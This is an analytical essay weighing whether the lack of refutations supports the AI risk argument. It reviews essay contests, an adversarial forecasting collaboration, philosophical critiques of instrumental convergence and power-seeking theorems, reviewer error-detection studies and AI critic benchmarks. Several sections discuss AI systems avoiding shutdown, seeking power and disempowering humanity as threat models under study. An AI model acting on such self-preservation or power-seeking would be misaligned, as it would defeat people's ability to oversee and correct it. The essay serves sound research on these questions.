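|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behavior |
| $37,500 | Wheaton | AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals is less than 1% likely by default |
| $37,500 | Freitas-Groff | Comparable past cases suggest starting probabilities for an AI takeover |
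| $25,000 | Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Bates | Forecasts of AI risk should allow for uncertainty in their inputs |

Pope and Wheaton come closest to attacking one of the five premises, that AI systems' goals will differ from what people want. The market argument is about timing, so someone could accept it and still think the five-premise argument is sound.

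When readers asked how much the winners had changed the judges' minds, Schukraft answered that the entries, taken together, had not changed them very much. He added that the contest sought challenges to Open Philanthropy's views, so it was no surprise that the winners were more skeptical than the judges. Nobody knows how valuable the other 129 entries were.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament whose results it considered "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the tournament had 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. So the best recent challenge, in the funder's view, was a set of low forecasts, which don't identify a false premise. One participant also complained that there was hardly any arguing in their part of the tournament.

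### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed its next project to produce more debate. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, wrote, and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. If the averages were close to these medians, the two groups spent about 1,200 hours in total.

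| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The discussion caused only part of this small convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap. They found moderate evidence against the idea that the two groups hadn't listened to each other, since each could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the gap. The participants looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar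 group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in almost all economically important fields by 2100 (90% for the skeptics and 88% for the worried group). But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the worried group.

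The skeptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the others had in mind the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, whatever the steps were.

That last difference matters when counting failed refutations, because a person who distrusts all long arguments can reject this one without finding a flaw in it, and may have no reason to examine each premise. The two groups nearly agreed on the first premise. For the other four, the skeptics' 0.12% implies an average of about 19% per premise, and the worried group's 20% implies about 69%. Two groups can disagree that much on every premise without either having shown that any of them is false.

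The collaboration searched hard for the reasons people disagree, but it asked for cruxes rather than errors. Most of the skeptics were general forecasters who may not have known enough about machine learning to find a technical mistake. The study, later published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), is better evidence that long discussion doesn't produce agreement than that the argument has no flaw.

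### Where the power-seeking premise came from

All of these efforts took place before the end of 2023. The critical work of the next three years consists mostly of papers by individual philosophers. Several of these papers address the premise that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

Steve Omohundro proposed in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would share some "drives", including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012, calling it instrumental convergence. He wrote that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal in a wide range of cases, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

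Mathematical work came later, including a formal model in 2015. The best-known result, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021), relies on counting. Suppose only the long run matters, and an AI can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three states and stay in any one of them forever. Four different rewards can be assigned to shutdown and the three room states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the AI does better by entering the room in the other 18.

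The general theorem covers any two choices where one leaves open a copy of every option the other leaves open. However the rewards are distributed among the states, at least as many ways of shuffling them favor the choice with more options as favor the other. Shutdown leaves almost no options, so most rewards make it worth avoiding. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that such systems would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

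Alex Turner, the lead author, soon had doubts about how people were using the theorem. He came to think he had been wrong to treat the reward as what a trained system wants. Developers use rewards to shape a system's behavior during training, and the system may end up with quite different goals, or with none that a reward function describes. A 2022 sequel showed that the result doesn't depend on perfectly optimal behavior, which made it more relevant to real systems.

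### What the critics found

Well-known AI researchers argued publicly about the premise in 2019. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's draft in 2021, Garfinkel was skeptical of the premise as stated, and Thorstad wanted more of a positive argument for it.

The first detailed philosophical critique grew out of a 2023 fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI. Gallow circulated a draft for comment, *Instrumental Convergence?*, which became *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants proponents that she has desires and that these are drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks which choices she would be more likely to make than chance would suggest.

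He found that Sia would lean toward choices that leave less to luck, keep her present desires, and give her more choices later. He found no general tendency toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Having more choices later sometimes means having more power, but not always. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking over the world would delay the delivery.

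Gallow also objected that Bostrom's own statement of the idea goes from "this would be useful" to "agents will probably pursue it", which doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet most don't try to become one, because of what they would have to give up and the chance of failing.

Thorstad developed the point in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and then at greater length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). There he separates three claims: that power is useful for most goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. Only the third supports the conclusion that AI could be catastrophic, and Thorstad finds no good argument for that claim. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't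 rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

One critic objects that Turner's theorem shows at most that AI systems would avoid being shut down, which is far short of wanting to disempower humanity. He also argues that it proves too much. Suppose designers replace shutdown with a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the AI can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and there are three outside it, the highest reward falls in Dreamland 10 times out of 13, so by the same counting most AI systems would choose to go there. If a defender of the theorem accepts this, the danger has an easy solution. If the defender replies that a clever AI would see Dreamland as shutdown under another name, then counting states was never a good guide to what the AI would do.

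Thorstad's last and most fundamental objection is that shuffling the rewards shows which goals an AI could have had, but not how likely training is to produce them. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her across, but that doesn't mean a decent person is decent only by luck.

His argument about today's language models is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave the right reasons. But as with the friendly chatbots, a system with bad goals could have given the same answer.

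Other philosophers have attacked different parts of the argument. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal and that the existing accounts don't work for his purpose. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), deny that a rational agent has to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer wants it and so isn't failing to pursue something it wants. If they are right, one of the three tendencies that Gallow accepted also disappears. The critics don't all agree about what is wrong, so their objections can't simply be combined.

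### Refuted, narrowed or left standing

The best defense so far is also a partial concession. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes with a wide range of probabilities. He proves that, on several natural definitions, an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose more power as less.

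But he also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options, because which one offers more power can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that would be happy with two of the outcomes and dreads the third should choose the first option. If it wants just one outcome and is indifferent between the others, it should choose the second, which gives it a 60% chance of success instead of 50%.

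The exception is absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would be at least as well off as in any other position, whatever its goals. Tarsney concludes that the premise is most useful for predicting the behavior of AI systems that have a good chance of getting close to absolute power. It is much less useful for systems in a world with many powerful actors, where seizing power is risky and takes a lot of resources.

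This makes premise 4 depend on other premises. Whether an AI could get near absolute power depends on how much more capable than people it is and whether people could stop it. Critics of premise 4 have therefore given proponents more reason to defend premises 1 and 5.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept part of Gallow's criticism. They agree that an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, much as a state can seek power without wiping out its rivals, and they leave open exactly how strong the convergence arguments are. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid Gallow's objection by deriving an AI's incentive to prevent people from overriding it, without assuming anything about how the AI's goals are distributed. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive and not its strength gives "an incentive, not a prediction", which is very close to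 Gallow's point.

Critics have not refuted the claim that power is useful for most goals. The inference from "useful" to "AI systems will probably pursue it" is invalid as Bostrom stated it, and several people who work on the subject now agree. The claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity is neither proved nor disproved. Critics have narrowed the premise without refuting it, so a proponent can still use a version that applies to AI systems with a real chance of taking over, but has to argue for it from what those systems would be like.

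*Institutional AI* (2026) still presents the convergence thesis without mentioning any objections to it. It says that the thesis "establishes" that certain aims raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals, and it describes self-preservation and resource acquisition as goals that advanced systems develop whatever their final objectives.

### What the early silence was worth

Gallow's draft came about 11 years after Bostrom's article and 15 after Omohundro's. It identified a simple mistake, which was to confuse wanting something with being willing to give something up for it. Anyone reading the standard definition could have noticed this.

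If critics had the same chance of exposing this mistake every year, an 11-year wait suggests a chance of about 9% a year. By 2017, five years after Bostrom's article, they would have had a 38% chance of exposing it. Someone who gave the argument a 30% chance of being sound in 2012, and had seen no refutation by 2017, should have raised that to about 41%.

That is probably too generous. It rests on a single case, in which somebody did find the mistake, and flaws that nobody has found yet would bring the average down. The chance also changed from year to year. In 2021, Open Philanthropy paid people to give their opinion of every step in Carlsmith's report, and within about eight months two of them had questioned this premise. Gallow worked on it during a fellowship. Southan, Ward and Semler's paper came out of a project involving the Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford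 that also published Thorstad's working paper. If the chance was only 2% a year before anyone was paying for criticism, five years without a refutation should have raised the 30% to only 32%.

People were therefore wrong to treat the lack of refutations in the 2010s as strong evidence for the premise, even though the premise has partly survived. Tarsney's narrower version dates only from 2025, so the lack of a refutation so far is very weak evidence for it.

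### Records worth keeping

Most of the figures in these calculations are guesses, but they don't have to be. The Forecasting Research Institute recorded how many hours its participants worked, and Carlsmith's reviewers gave a probability for each step. Neither practice is difficult. A project that combined them could report how many hours people with relevant training had spent on each premise, which would show if nobody had looked closely at premise 5.

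Critics' training matters as much as the hours they spend searching. The recent critics of premise 4 are mostly philosophers using decision theory, and they talk to one another. Gallow and Tarsney both thank Simon Goldstein, Nate Sharadin and Elliott Thornley for comments, and Tarsney also thanks Thorstad. This is normal in good academic work, but it means that three papers from this group are not three independent searches. Gallow ends by calling for less speculation and more careful empirical work, which would need people who train and test AI systems. A record of who read whose drafts, and who paid for the work, would help readers judge how likely the critics are to share blind spots.

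Contests should publish more than the winning entries. If Open Philanthropy had collected and published its judges' estimates from before and after they read the finalists, readers would know which arguments had changed the judges' minds and by how much. Critics who examine a premise and find nothing wrong should also say so. They rarely have a reason to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether ten people have checked a premise or nobody has read it.

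Even complete records of critics' searches would measure only effort. A critic can spend 80 hours on an argument and miss a mistake on the first page. The only way to find out how often that happens is to test critics on arguments with known mistakes.

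## How often critics find a flaw that is there

Medical researchers have tested journal reviewers by adding errors to a paper, sending it to them and counting how many of the errors they report. Fiona Godlee and William Baxt each published such an experiment with colleagues in 1998, and Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger one in 2008.

### Nine errors in a medical paper

Schroter's team used three published reports of randomized controlled trials. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, they removed anything that identified the original authors and asked 607 reviewers to take part. Each paper contained nine major errors and five minor ones. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper and found an average of 2.58 to about 3 of the major errors. On average,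 reviewers therefore missed roughly 70% of the major errors.

Some reviewers were much better than others. On the paper where reviewers caught the fewest errors on average, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors. If all the reviewers had been equally likely to catch any given error, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. By a rough calculation, reviewers one standard deviation above average in skill would catch about four of the nine errors, and those one below would catch only one.

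Reviewers are no better at finding mistakes that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers noticed only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials.

Training has done little to improve reviewers' performance. *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* (2007) cites a randomized trial in which its effect was small and short-lived. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of workshops, self-teaching packages, mentoring or feedback from editors, with 616 reviewers in total. It found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the trials differed enough that a modest benefit is still possible. In the one trial that measured time, trained reviewers spent 117 minutes on a paper and the others 109.

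It is also hard to pick good critics in advance. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics did not predict better reviews. The only predictors were working in a teaching hospital and being less than ten years out of training. Editors' ratings are not counts of errors found, and an earlier study found that training in statistics or epidemiology helped. Still, these results are a reason for caution when someone says that eminent people have read an AI risk argument and found nothing wrong with it.

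### AI systems looking for errors

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems the same kind of test in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. Their test, SPOT, uses 83 recent papers from ten fields. The papers contain 91 errors that were serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction and that the original authors had admitted. The best of the ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error, so a reader would have had to check about 16 reports to find one of the known errors.

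Those scores date from the spring of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best systems would find today. SPOT's results on repeated attempts are still useful. A single run of o3 found 18.4% of the errors, by a slightly different count, and four runs together found 37.8%. If the runs had been independent and the errors equally hard, four runs would have found about 56%. Part of the shortfall came from duplicated or manipulated images, which made up 27 of the 91 errors. In four runs, o3 found none of these, but it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs.

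SPOT probably makes detection look easier than it is, because somebody had already found every error in it. Son and colleagues took the errors from retraction notices and from PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. Flaws that nobody has found yet are likely to be harder to detect.

Models can also be too generous. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 machine-learning research proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a leading conference, and used the original reviewers' scores to label them as more or less sound. *rTaste* (2026), a later study of research judgment, cites their work as showing that models lean strongly toward approval. This makes an AI critic's approval less useful than its objections. A person can check a flaw that the model points out, but approval gives them nothing to check, and a critic that approves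 of nearly everything would also have approved of a bad argument.

### Judging arguments without an answer key

People can usually agree on an error in an equation once somebody points it out, but this is less true of errors in philosophy. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) tries to get around the lack of agreed answers in philosophy by rating critiques instead of conclusions. Philosophers may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true, but people on both sides can often agree that a particular objection to it is good. The raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several questions, including how central its target is to the argument, how much damage it does and whether its claims are correct.

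One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique wrongly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A second critique points out that the moral claim is hidden in the other premise, because if all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness, even though it had noted that the premise describes a belief.

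Newer models are better at this. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined tests of logical consistency and decision theory with a larger version of the dataset, which has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. They estimate that even a perfect model would score only about 91 out of 100, because the experts' own ratings contain some noise. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and scores have risen steadily since late 2024. According to Epoch AI, the score on the critique part is the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100, and its estimated ceiling is about 85.

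A model with a high score on that part is good at recognizing strong critiques, which is the last of the four steps to a refutation, but it may not be able to find the flaws itself. The score also depends heavily on the judgment of one researcher, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the arguments, though four to six people independently rated about 50 of them as a check. In the 2025 version, critiques written by models were disproportionately weak and long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong, so a model could score fairly well by recognizing the style.

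Cooper and colleagues have a second method that comes closer to testing whether models can find flaws. One model writes a new critique of a position, and another rates it after seeing how the experts rated existing critiques of the same position. They say the ratings are fairly accurate, but they don't yet include this method in the index.

### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Most of the other models did about as well as a coin toss, and the lowest scored about 41%. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten percentage points in either direction, so a score somewhat below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a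 model judges worse than a coin toss.

TASTE measures how well models judge between proposals, which is a different skill from finding flaws. A proposal can lose a comparison because it is dull or unimportant, even if everything in it is correct. A model could also be bad at predicting researchers' preferences but good at spotting invalid steps.

The human results may be more relevant here than the models' scores. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Baig and colleagues found that before any discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, the preferences they held with strong confidence matched other researchers' 68% of the time. The 77% applies only to pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two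 points apart out of five, so these were the easier cases. Some of the initial disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the text.

A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and that the model did little thinking either. The figure is right, since each researcher had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them. People who spent a week on each proposal would probably agree more often. But many people accept or dismiss the AI risk argument after spending less than ten minutes on it, and *TASTE* suggests that quick verdicts, even from specialists, are close to noise.

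AI systems do much better when they can run an experiment and measure the result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended machine-learning problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Twenty-four human experts attempted the same problems, with at least two on each. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power. AI critics should therefore be most useful where experiments or proofs can check a claim, as with the theorems about power-seeking. They may be less reliable at judging whether "goal" means the same thing in two premises.

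### From medical papers to arguments about AI

Reviewers with the lowest average in Schroter's experiment caught 2.58 of nine errors, which gives a 29% chance of catching any one error. Suppose a critic has the same chance of catching a flaw in the AI risk argument, and is certain to have read the argument, to publish any flaw they find and to convince other readers. The detection probability is then 29%, and if the critic reports nothing, someone who gave the argument a 30% chance of being sound should raise that to about 38%. With the more realistic chances used earlier of 80% for reading, 60% for publishing and 70% for recognition, the detection probability falls below 10% and the estimate rises only from 30% to 32%.

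The 29% may be too low for a serious critic. A journal reviewer spends about two hours on a paper, whereas some of the philosophers who examined premise 4, that AI systems will gain power at people's expense, worked on it for months. A reviewer who has found three major errors also has good reason to recommend rejection and stop looking, so the count may understate what reviewers could have found. If a paper has nine errors and a reviewer has an independent 29% chance of catching each, the reviewer will catch at least one of them 95% of the time. Critics should therefore find a flaw much sooner in an AI risk argument with many mistakes than in one with a single mistake.

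Other differences suggest the rate is too high. Reviewers of medical trials know roughly what to check, such as whether the researchers assigned patients at random and whether they lost track of too many. Critics of an informal argument about future AI have no such checklist, and its flaws often lie in vague concepts. For example, premise 2 says that AI systems will pursue goals. If this means only that they will tend to steer toward certain outcomes, a chess program qualifies. Premise 4 seems to need something stronger, such as a lasting aim that a system will go to great lengths to achieve. Someone who switches from the first meaning to the second has made a mistake, but a sympathetic reader may think the stronger meaning was intended all along.

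Schroter's team also knew where the errors were, so a reviewer who spotted one didn't have to persuade anybody. In SPOT, the original authors had already acknowledged the errors. Nobody has a list of known errors for the AI risk argument. Until people agree whether Nate Soares or David Thorstad is right about how hard aligned systems will be to build, they can't say whether the flaw is in the argument or in Thorstad's critique.

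The chance that one critic finds the flaw in an afternoon is therefore probably below 29%, at least if the flaw is a vague concept and not an arithmetic error. The chance could be much higher for a whole community working over several years, unless its members miss the same things.

### Cheap criticism in bulk

AI systems could make it cheap to employ many critics. A company or foundation could have thousands of AI agents read every premise of every published version of the argument, including premises that people have neglected. When a proponent repairs the argument, the agents could search the new version for flaws the same day, whereas a serious human critic might not examine it for years. They could also record every search that found nothing, which human critics rarely do.

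But the number of agents would be a poor measure of how thoroughly they had searched. The results for o3 on SPOT are consistent with it being unable to detect 58% of the errors and having a 44% chance of catching each of the others in any one run. In that case, four runs would find 38% of the errors, and a thousand would find 42%. The real pattern is surely messier, but running the same critic again doesn't reveal errors it is unable to detect.

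Using different models can help catch more flaws. GPT-4.1, which was much weaker than o3 overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated images in four runs, while o3 found none. OpenAI released both models in the same week of April 2025.

Different AI models may have the same blind spots when they evaluate an AI risk argument. They were trained on many of the same books, papers and forum posts, including Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writings, the best-known objections and the standard replies. They may therefore all produce the objections that appeared most often in that training data and miss one that nobody has written down. Their later training could also give them the same weaknesses. Cooper and colleagues suggest that training a model to please its users could worsen its judgment, and that safety training could make it worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. A hundred models with these weaknesses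 would tend to miss the same flaws, even if a different company had made each one.

Large numbers of objections are also hard to sort. If AI critics produced 10,000 and only 6% were correct, as with o3, people would have to find about 600 correct objections among 9,400 incorrect ones. Other AI systems could do some of the sorting, and the scores for judging critiques suggest that they are getting better at it. But if they tend to miss the same things as the critics, they may reject the most original objections. Proponents who had read a few dozen bad objections might reasonably stop reading, and some would then claim that all 10,000 had failed.

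### Planting flaws in AI risk arguments

An experiment like Schroter's could reduce most of this uncertainty. Researchers would plant flaws in AI risk arguments and count how many critics caught them.

Researchers could write 40 short arguments, each defending one premise of the AI risk argument over a few pages. They would plant one flaw in each of 30 and leave the other ten unchanged. Some flaws should be easy to find, such as counting the same survey twice as evidence. Others should be conceptual, such as changing the meaning of "goal" from one page to the next. Researchers could also reuse a mistake that fooled people for years, such as the step from "power would be useful" to "the system will seek power", and give it to critics who don't know the debate. All the texts would have to be new, because an AI system might otherwise notice that a passage differed from the published original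 without understanding what was wrong with it.

The lack of an answer key is the main difficulty. Before the experiment starts, a panel with equal numbers of proponents and skeptics should examine each planted flaw, with its location marked, and judge whether it is a flaw. The researchers would replace any flaw the panel couldn't agree on and publish how often this happened. If the panel rejected half of the conceptual flaws and none of the arithmetical ones, that would be a useful result in itself, because it would show how often competent people fail to recognize a flaw even when someone points it out.

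The critics should include philosophers, machine-learning engineers, forecasters and several AI systems. None of them should know how many arguments contain a planted flaw. If 25 people read each argument for two hours, the experiment would take 2,000 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $200,000. That is slightly less than Open Philanthropy offered in prizes for its 2023 essay contest. The AI systems would add little to the cost.

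The most important number would be the share of planted flaws that each kind of critic caught. The ten untouched arguments would show how often critics report flaws that the panel doesn't accept. The researchers should also compare which flaws the different groups caught. Suppose the philosophers as a group caught 12 of the 30, and so did the engineers. If the two groups were independent, we would expect them to catch about 19 different flaws between them. If they caught only 13, adding engineers to a group of philosophers would help very little, at least for flaws of this kind.

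A second set of readers, who hadn't seen the answer key, could then judge the critics' reports. This group should include both proponents and skeptics, and it should also judge reports about skeptical essays with planted flaws. The researchers could measure the proponents' bias by how much more readily they accepted correct objections to the skeptical essays than to the AI risk arguments, and the skeptics' bias by the reverse comparison.

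Critics would probably also find some flaws that nobody had planted. Software engineers have estimated how many bugs remain in a program by adding some on purpose, seeing what share of them testers find, and assuming that the testers found the same share of the real ones. If critics caught 12 of the 30 planted flaws, or 40%, and also found four unplanted ones that the panel accepted, the same assumption would imply about ten unplanted flaws, six of them still hidden. The true number could well be higher, since any flaw the researchers had unknowingly copied from the published literature would already have got past years of readers.

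## When skeptics ignore the argument instead of rebutting it

An experiment with planted flaws would show how often critics catch flaws in arguments they read. But most AI researchers have never published anything about the AI risk argument, and many have probably never read it closely. How much evidence their silence provides depends on how they choose which arguments to read.

Suppose that, of another 1,000 arguments, 300 are sound and 700 are flawed. Suppose also that experts engage with 60% of the sound ones but only 20% of the flawed ones, because flawed arguments often look unpromising from the first page. Experts find the flaw in 70% of the flawed arguments they engage with, and they never find fault with a sound one.

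| | Sound | Flawed | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All arguments | 300 | 700 | – | 30% |
| Not refuted | 300 | 602 | 1.16 | 33% |
| Examined and not refuted | 180 | 42 | 10 | 81% |
| Ignored | 120 | 560 | 0.5 | 18% |

Nobody has refuted the 222 arguments that survived an examination or the 680 that experts ignored. Learning only that an argument is unrefuted should barely change someone's confidence in it. If they also learn that experts examined the argument, they should become much more confident than they were at the start, and if they learn that experts ignored it, they should become less confident.

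Only part of the ratio of 10 comes from surviving criticism. Experts are three times as likely to engage with a sound argument as with a flawed one, so their engagement alone contributes a factor of 3. Surviving their examination contributes the remaining factor of 3.3.

Outsiders often can't tell whether experts have examined an argument, because critics who find nothing wrong rarely say so. If none of them do, the ratio is 1.16 again.

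### When experts go after bad arguments

The ratio of 0.5 depends on experts preferring to engage with good arguments. If they instead engage with 20% of sound arguments and 60% of flawed ones, they ignore 80% of the sound arguments and 40% of the flawed ones. Being ignored then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises a 30% prior to 46%. Because being examined is now evidence of a flaw, an argument that is examined and survives has a ratio of only 1.1, which raises the prior to 32%.

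In general, the ratio for an ignored argument is

(1 − share of sound arguments examined) / (1 − share of flawed arguments examined)

If experts choose what to read for reasons unrelated to whether it is sound, the ratio is 1 and being ignored means nothing.

Experts ignore some bad arguments and rebut others. Physicists rarely answer letters about perpetual motion machines, but biologists have written books against creationism because creationists wanted schools to teach it. Experts can safely ignore a bad argument that has no influence. When hardly anyone outside a few forums had heard of the AI risk argument, experts' lack of interest was probably mild evidence against it. Now that Hinton and Bengio have endorsed the worry and politicians discuss it, an expert who thinks the argument is bad has much more reason to explain why. Continued silence should therefore count against the argument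 less than it once did, and might count slightly in its favor.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied when people can learn something from an absence of news, including in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). His newspaper article *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* (2022) points out that anyone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower collapsed can assume it is still standing. It also describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply around the world, because he thought he would have heard about it. The fall was real but had received little coverage.

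Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list five conditions that Goldberg considers sufficient for this kind of reasoning to be reliable. For a reader who reasons that they would have heard if the AI risk argument had a flaw, the conditions amount to this:

1. **Source existence:** there is a group that the reader relies on for news of such flaws.
2. **Reliable coverage:** the group would find a flaw and report it.
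3. **Sufficient interval:** it has had enough time to do so.
4. **Silence:** the reader has heard no such report.
5. **Receptivity:** the reader would have noticed a report if there had been one.

The Eiffel Tower easily meets all five, but the AI risk argument does much worse. No newspaper or institute has the job of reporting flaws in it, so readers rely on scattered forums, journals and blogs. The 11 years between Bostrom's article and Gallow's draft suggest that a sufficient interval can be long, and Tarsney's version of premise 4 dates only from 2025. As for receptivity, Søren Elverlin had come across Garfinkel's written criticisms and set them aside.

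Pedersen and Kallestrup add that reports have to spread beyond the people who first have the information, a point they credit to the philosopher Axel Gelfert. A rebuttal in a working paper on a philosophy department's website may never reach the people who say nobody has refuted the argument. Suppose critics had a 50% chance of exposing a flaw if there were one, but a reader would have heard about only half of their successes. For this reader, not having heard of a refutation has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 instead of 2, and raises a 30% prior to 36% instead of 46%.

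Readers can be in this position without knowing it. *The myth of the good epistemic bubble* (Sheeks, 2023) quotes the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's definition of an epistemic bubble as a social structure that has "inadequate coverage through a process of exclusion by omission". In an echo chamber, by contrast, members actively discredit outside voices. A forum whose readers link mostly to one another could be a bubble even if they would give any critic a fair hearing. So could a university department where nobody talks about AI risk. A researcher there might think colleagues would have mentioned any serious case for worrying.

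Epistemic bubbles are most harmful when a missing critique finally arrives. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, connects Goldberg's work with argumentation theory and holds that good coverage can justify dismissing a surprising claim. That is reasonable when a stranger announces that the Eiffel Tower has fallen. In *Informal Logic*, Patrick Bondy (2026) examines the uses and limits of such reasoning, particularly inside epistemic bubbles. A proponent who meets a correct critique may reply that somebody would already have pointed out such an obvious flaw. If they count past silence as support for the argument and then use it to reject the first critic, no critique can lower their confidence.

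### Does silence mean agreement?

A proponent could make the bolder claim that experts who don't object have accepted the argument. Goldberg defends a version of this for ordinary conversation. *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) explains Goldberg's view that when people are cooperating in a conversation, a speaker is entitled by default to expect that anyone who rejects a claim will say so. A listener who silently disagrees risks misleading the others. Goldberg points to proverbs in ten languages that equate silence with assent, and to organizations that treat a proposal as accepted if nobody objects.

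He allows many exceptions. The listener may be in a huge crowd, face serious consequences for objecting, or think the subject too trivial to argue about. The exchange may also not be a cooperative conversation, as when a stranger on a train won't stop talking.

Others think the exceptions are too common for there to be any such default. Lackey, in *Silence and Objecting* (2018), gives five reasons why silence often doesn't signal acceptance:

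- People ration their objections, because others stop listening to someone who objects to everything.
- They may lack the status or power to object.
- They may be shy, or come from a culture that discourages open disagreement.
- Silence has several meanings even within one culture, and can express disapproval as well as assent.
- They may be tired, busy or thinking about something else.

Lackey adds that other people usually can't tell why someone stayed silent. Anyone who took every silence as acceptance would often be wrong, even among family.

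Klieber looks for cases where none of Goldberg's exceptions applies and silence still means no. In one, a woman tells her father that she and her partner have decided to get married, and he looks at them for an uncomfortably long time without speaking. Klieber based the example on her own parents, who never married, partly because of her grandfather's silence. She concludes that people have to interpret each silence in its context.

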